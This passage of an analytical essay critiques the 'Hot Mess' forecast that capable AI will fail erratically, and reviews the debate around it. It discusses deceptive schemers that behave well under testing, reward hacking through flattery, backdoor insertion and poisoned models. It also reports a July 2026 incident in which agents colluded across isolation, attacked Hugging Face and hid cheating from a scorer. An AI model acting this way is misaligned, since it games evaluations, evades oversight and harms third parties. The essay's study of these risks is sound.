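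An alternative is to choose new tasks for each model so that its success rate is always the same, for example 50%. Any difference in error-incoherence would then come from how the failures are distributed. This avoids the main flaw in the exam comparisons, but the models would be doing very different tasks. GPT-4's 50% horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes half the time, is about four minutes, long enough for a person to look up a fact. Claude Mythos Preview's is at least two working days. A difference between them could come from the kind of work as much as from the models.

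Hardly any tasks are suitable for the newest models. METR's longest tasks take a human about 30 hours, and it considers horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current suite. Nguyen and Fithian think extending the suite much further would be difficult. They also warn that longer tasks might not keep getting harder for AI models at the same rate, so a model's horizon could jump or stall without a matching change in its ability.

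## Predictions for much more capable systems

Hardly any existing tasks are long enough to test the newest models, so claims about far more capable systems must rely on extrapolation. Hägele and colleagues extrapolate in their abstract, where they expect a future in which AIs "sometimes cause industrial accidents" through unpredictable misbehavior but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

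They argue that the longer a model reasons or acts, the larger the erratic share of its errors, and that making models larger doesn't reliably shrink that share. People will give more capable systems longer and harder tasks, so when those systems fail, most of the error should be erratic. Such a failure should look more like an accident at a power plant than an attempt to seize control of the plant.

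The finding about length has the best support, even if unusually long reasoning is partly a sign that an attempt is already going badly. The claim about size is modest enough to hold despite noisy data, and people will almost certainly give better systems longer tasks. The last step is the weakest, because the experiments measured how much answers and test results vary between attempts, and none involved an accident or an attempt to seize control. Hägele and colleagues read variance as a sign of accidents and bias as a sign of wrong goals, but a model can also be consistently wrong because it lacks knowledge or because the answer key is faulty.

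When Hägele and colleagues revised their blog post, they softened the forecast slightly by changing "evidence" to "a piece of evidence". In the paper's ethics statement, they suggest that safety work should focus more on preventing unpredictable accidents, and not solely on defending against coherent malicious behavior. One LessWrong commenter, who had expected such failures for years, thought engineers could reduce them with STAMP and STPA, two industrial safety methods that treat accidents as failures to control a whole system.

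### Scaling laws against thought experiments

Sohl-Dickstein defended the extrapolation by arguing that current progress in AI comes from the discovery that scaling laws for a model's loss often hold from toy systems up to intelligent models. He expects measured relationships between kinds of error to predict the failures of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. In 2023, he had complained that people who write about AI risk tend to imagine one part of a system, such as its intelligence, becoming infinite while the rest stays the same, and then reason in words about what would happen.

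In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected to two steps in the forecast, extending trend lines from tiny models to superintelligence and then inferring from those lines how such a system would think.

Sohl-Dickstein is right that even a rough measurement can correct a purely verbal argument. But the scaling laws he appeals to describe a model's total loss. Error-incoherence is a ratio between two shrinking quantities, and whether it rises or falls depends on a small difference between their scaling exponents. So someone could predict a future model's total error well and still be badly wrong about how much of it is erratic.

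The invented power laws from the exam section illustrate this over a longer range. Bias² and variance both start at 0.5, but bias² falls with an exponent of 0.3 and variance with an exponent of 0.1.

| Model size | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting size | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 10 times larger | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| 100 times larger | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
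| 1,000 times larger | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.80 |

After a thousandfold increase in size, total error has fallen by about 69%, and four-fifths of the remaining error is erratic. If real tasks followed these laws, the forecast would be right about their mix of failures.

The result is very sensitive to the exponents, though. If variance fell with an exponent of 0.25 instead of 0.1, error-incoherence would reach only 0.59, and with an exponent of 0.35 it would drop to 0.41. The trend for the hardest Qwen3 questions is too noisy to confidently distinguish between these values. The Gemma 3 models also span only a 27-fold range in size, so a thousandfold extrapolation covers about twice as many orders of magnitude as the data.

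### A larger share is not a larger danger

Even if the table were exactly right, we could learn little from it about how dangerous the larger model is. The larger model has half the original model's variance and about an eighth of its bias², so it has less of both kinds of error on each task.

The number of tasks may grow too. If people gave the larger model ten times as many tasks, the total systematic error would be about 26% higher than before (10 × 0.126 = 1.26), even though its share of all error would have fallen from a half to a fifth.

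The harm per failure also matters. As a simplification, suppose the two parts of the error are separate failures, 80% of them erratic and 20% systematic. The systematic failures would still cause most of the harm if each were more than four times as harmful as an erratic one. Failures of a model that steadily works toward something harmful might well exceed that threshold. But an erratic failure that causes an accident at a chemical plant could also be far worse than most systematic errors, such as always misquoting a date. Error-incoherence doesn't measure severity, so the forecast needs a separate argument that a more erratic future would be safer.

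Hägele and colleagues claim that erratic systems would pose a different kind of danger, which would change what safety researchers should work on. The original blog post warned that "Incoherent AI isn't safe AI", and in 2023 Sohl-Dickstein had called for continued work on alignment.

### Fixed tasks and tasks that get harder

The power laws describe a fixed set of tasks, which gets easier as models get larger. If people kept giving models the same work, erratic error in this example would halve, from 0.50 to 0.25, even as its share of total error rose to 0.80.

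The forecast is about tasks that get harder as models improve. If people always chose work on which a model's total error was 1.00, and the erratic share still rose from 0.50 to 0.80, erratic error would also rise from 0.50 to 0.80. So the same change in the share can occur in a model that becomes half as erratic or in one that becomes considerably more erratic, depending on what people ask it to do.

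The second case needs an additional assumption, because the researchers fitted their scaling laws to fixed questions. No one can tell from those laws how the erratic share would change if the questions got harder at the same time.

METR's repeated runs allow a rough check of the forecast, because the 50% horizon moves to longer tasks as models improve. The estimate based on Zhao's figures did not show a higher share of erratic errors in stronger models at their 50% horizons. This is only weak evidence against the forecast, because the estimate is so rough.

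Future systems will probably do both the tasks models do now and harder ones. A company that uses a model to process invoices will see fewer errors when a better model comes out, because the invoices won't get harder. It can catch many of the remaining erratic errors by running the model several times. A software company may instead give the better model a project that takes weeks, and the forecast could still apply to that project.

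### Optimizers among dynamical systems

Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect erratic failures. They argue that optimizers of a fixed objective have measure zero among all dynamical systems, so a language model acts as one only if training makes it do so.

Hägele and colleagues add in their blog post that the number of constraints needed for steady progress toward a goal often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in the state space. For example, if a system had to be constrained at ten positions along every dimension, three dimensions would require 1,000 constraints and six would require a million. The researchers expect it to get harder to make models act as optimizers as they become more capable, because more capable models have more possible states and actions.

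RobertM thought this was a vacuous way of defining superintelligence out of existence. He quoted a rebuttal by Claude Opus 4.5 instead of writing his own. According to the rebuttal, every interesting property is just as rare, and training selects for the useful ones.

Sohl-Dickstein agreed with the rebuttal and said it was his point, since developers have to work hard to get nearly every property they want. On this reading, the argument claims only that coherence takes work to achieve, and it gives no special reason to expect incoherence.

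RobertM also replied to that weaker claim, writing that AI companies are already working very hard to build systems that reliably solve difficult problems over long periods, and that there are reasons to think this property is easier to train than others. Sohl-Dickstein answered that a model trained until it made no errors would be a perfect optimizer, but it would also be perfectly aligned with its training goal. He argued that the important question is how a powerful but imperfect model deviates from perfection, and that the difficulty of building optimizers doesn't settle it.

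The exponential growth argument is also weaker than it looks, because one simple rule can satisfy an enormous number of constraints. In a bowl-shaped valley, a small enough step downhill makes progress from every position, whether the valley has two dimensions or two million. Real tasks are rarely that simple, but training might find general rules for many of them. Without an estimate of how often it will, the argument can't be used to predict how fast the erratic share of errors should change with model size.

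Another LessWrong commenter considered the behavior of today's models largely irrelevant. The commenter argued that a data center full of AIs would have to work together on long, complex projects to produce anything useful. The necessary coherence might come from larger models, the software around them, later stages of training or an entirely different kind of system. If so, a trend measured in single models could hold indefinitely and still be little help in predicting how the systems people eventually build from them behave.

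### What small errors reveal about a system's aims

RobertM was not reassured by the idea of a model that rarely errs and whose few errors are almost all erratic. Sohl-Dickstein replied that if such a model pursued a goal nobody had trained it to pursue, the goal would vary between copies of the model and over time. He made an exception for models trained directly toward a harmful goal.

His answer assumes that the model's errors on the measured tasks show how it would pursue other goals, which may not be true. A model could answer exam questions almost perfectly, with a few random slips, and still have a stable tendency to do something harmful in situations that no exam covers. Its measured errors would look erratic, but they would give no evidence about that tendency.

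A tiny bias is also less reassuring when a model is heavily used. If a model always got one task in a million wrong in the same way, and people gave it a billion tasks a day, it would repeat that failure 1,000 times a day.

### A model that behaves well during tests

The hardest case for any behavioral measure is a model that hides a goal its developers would reject and behaves well while they are watching. Safety researchers often call this a deceptive schemer. RobertM wrote that the paper "basically assumes away the possibility" of such a model.

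Sohl-Dickstein disagreed, writing that a deceptive schemer fits the framework because it would consistently bring about a particular unwanted outcome, which is what bias means. RobertM's concern, as with the synthetic experiment, was that such a model could look friendly while someone was measuring it.

Sohl-Dickstein is right about how the framework would classify the harmful act, and RobertM is right that a test might never record it. But even if a test recorded every such act, the overall ratio might not show the problem. Suppose a model succeeds at ordinary tasks 98% of the time and fails the rest at random. Once in every 1,000 tasks, it has a chance to act on a hidden goal, and it always does.

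In tests without any such opportunities, the pass-or-fail version of error-incoherence would be 0.98. If researchers could measure all of the model's tasks, including the opportunities, it would still be about 0.93, because the model makes about 20 random mistakes for every deliberate act. Measuring only the opportunities would give an error-incoherence of 0, but researchers would have to know which tasks those were. If the model acted on its goal in only some runs, part of that error would count as variance, as with the coding assistant that occasionally inserts a backdoor.

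Hägele and colleagues acknowledge part of this limitation, writing that their need for well-defined targets limits what they can confidently measure about hidden objectives. The accident forecast therefore depends on the assumption that current and future models have no hidden goals that the tests missed, which the measurements can't support.

### Why erratic errors might still be good news

David Johnston gave the most careful argument for taking the results seriously despite these problems. As in his reading of the synthetic experiment, he argues that if capability improves faster than alignment, as in the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's account of misalignment, a system will be able to achieve its wrong objective, so its failures will be consistent.

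Johnston then considered a capable system that picks a wrong objective at random. If it lost track of what it was doing yesterday, it might choose another objective today and undo its own work. It would act incompetently even though it was capable of much more. He concluded that erratic failure is in some tension with the kind of powerful system people fear.

If capability doesn't outrun alignment, an advanced system in an unfamiliar situation would be more likely to make a mistake than to pursue the wrong thing competently. Those mistakes could be random or depend on unimportant details. High variance and low bias in a very powerful model would therefore be evidence that its capability had not outrun its alignment. Johnston didn't know whether this was good evidence, but he thought it fairly clearly pointed that way.

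His reasoning about direction is sound, but a system can avoid the tension he describes. A model might settle on a different wrong objective at the start of each run and keep to it until the end. It could be quite competent within each run and still have high error-incoherence, which only measures variation between runs. The tension does apply to a plan that requires many separate runs to cooperate over months.

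The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the same results would have been otherwise. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that capability will outrun alignment. They would expect today's models to show mostly erratic errors on long tasks with a probability of 60% if it will and 75% if it won't. After seeing such errors, they should lower their estimate from 50% to about 44%. These numbers are invented, but a small change seems about right, since current models make many mistakes on long tasks in either case.

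Johnston seems to have reached a similar view. He later described the well-calibrated version of the paper's message as "extremely weak evidence" that much more capable AI will be more prone to confusion than to scheming. RobertM, who already doubted that a misaligned superintelligence would be anything other than a deceptive schemer, asked whether he should now consider that even less likely. Johnston replied that evidence of alignment keeping up with capability should instead make a misaligned superintelligence of any kind seem less likely.

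The existing models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned are a poor test of Johnston's argument because they provide little evidence about whether a capable system with a wrong goal would be erratic. Graham and colleagues examined a version of GPT-4.1 trained on harmless-looking facts that together match Adolf Hitler's biography. Earlier researchers had reported that it took on a Hitler persona, but Graham and colleagues found that it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was. They concluded that it had no coherent persona and tended to bring up Nazi concepts in any context. They warn that damage from such narrow training may limit what researchers can learn from these models about coherent misaligned behavior.

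### When the best strategy is random

Johnston had made an exception for situations where behaving randomly is at least as good as any fixed choice. Another commenter thought this exception was large enough to undermine the whole measure. In many games, the best strategy is to vary moves unpredictably, so a perfect player would look very incoherent.

Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example. A player that chooses among the three moves at random, with equal probability, can't lose on average, whatever its opponent does. Any two of its moves will differ two-thirds of the time. A player that always chooses rock is completely consistent, but anyone who notices can beat it every time.

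Whether the random player counts as erratic depends on the target the researcher measures it against. If the target is the best achievable average score, the player makes no error. Against an equally good opponent, it wins a third of the time, so if the target is to win every round, its error-incoherence is about 0.33, even though no strategy could do better. Sohl-Dickstein made a related point when RobertM called a rock extremely coherent. He replied that error-incoherence is undefined for a rock until someone specifies a training objective and a way to compare outcomes with it.

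The objection matters little for the exam results, since choosing letters at random doesn't help on a question with one right answer. It matters more for extrapolation. In computer security or negotiation, a capable system might do better by being unpredictable. If it tried a different route into the same computer on each attempt, a researcher would find high variance in its actions but perhaps almost none in whether it got in. To tell whether the variation was accidental or strategic, the researcher would have to measure the outcome the system was working toward, which may not be known in advance.

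The commenter also pointed out that variety can be valuable. They used language models for creative writing and considered too little variation a serious problem. Developers who want models to explore new ideas may therefore preserve some variance on purpose, so if future models' answers still vary, that would not necessarily mean the models were failing.

### When training rewards the wrong thing

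Hägele and colleagues limit their forecast to goals that nobody trained a model to pursue. In their blog post, they say that coherent pursuit of badly chosen training goals remains a problem. For example, a company that wants a customer-service model to solve customers' problems might train it to get high ratings. The model could then learn to flatter customers or promise refunds it can't give. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the developers didn't intend.

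Greater skill doesn't correct a mistake in the objective, so Hägele and colleagues worry that this part of the bias would make up most of the remaining error as other errors shrink.

The earlier power laws can show the effect. Suppose 0.10 of the starting bias² comes from the objective and never shrinks, while the other 0.40 and the variance fall as before. The largest models in this table are impossible to build and are included only to show where the trend leads.

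| Model size | Bias² from the objective | Other bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting size | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A thousand times larger | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| A million times larger | 0.10 | 0.006 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| A billion times larger | 0.10 | 0.0008 | 0.06 | 0.38 |

Error-incoherence rises at first, then falls below its starting value. A researcher who tested only the smaller models would see a steady increase and might expect it to continue. Errors in an exam's answer key would have the same effect, since they also create bias that better models can't remove.

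This exception could make much of the forecast wrong. The researchers say their tasks largely left out the kind of error they expect to persist. Developers of general-purpose assistants can't write down everything they want, so some misspecification seems unavoidable. If the errors it causes remain while others vanish, the most capable systems' failures would be consistent rather than erratic. How soon this happens depends on the size of the persistent error, which none of the experiments measured.

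The researchers conclude that work on reward hacking and goal misspecification becomes relatively more important. RobertM rejected this conclusion because it relied on their claim about model size, but it doesn't have to rely on that claim. Bias from a badly chosen objective persists whether or not larger models are more erratic in other ways, so there would still be reason to work on it even if the accident forecast were wrong.

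### The July 2026 incident

A well-documented recent failure looks more like this exception than like a reactor meltdown. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate during a security test and together attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answer keys. They were trying to get passing scores on tasks that were often impossible to solve honestly, and much of their effort was based on a mistaken belief about how the scorer would judge them.

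So the behavior was both purposeful and mistaken, and neither "accident" nor "pursuit of a wrong goal" describes it well on its own. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the same investigation, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, although many worked on ways to hide their cheating from the scorer.

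This incident doesn't refute the accident forecast, and it can't be used to estimate what share of errors are erratic. METR analyzed only agents that had joined the shared message board, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. The rest may have solved their tasks, given up or failed in unrelated ways. The agents also influenced one another, whereas error-incoherence is measured across independent attempts. An idea that only one isolated agent in a thousand would have had can spread through a connected group until hundreds act on it. An error that would have added to the variance between separate runs then becomes a consistent failure of the whole group.

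Collecting more incidents wouldn't show what share of failures are erratic, because people investigate some kinds of failure much more often than others. Suppose that out of 1,000 serious failures, 900 were erratic and 100 involved sustained pursuit of a wrong goal. If investigators published reports on 1% of the erratic failures and half of the others, there would be 9 reports on the first kind and 50 on the second. About 85% of the published cases would involve pursuit of a wrong goal, although the true figure was 10%. Reports could also understate that figure, since a successful deception might never be discovered. To estimate the share, researchers would have to run isolated agents many times on the same tasks and classify every failure, including the dull ones that nobody would otherwise report.
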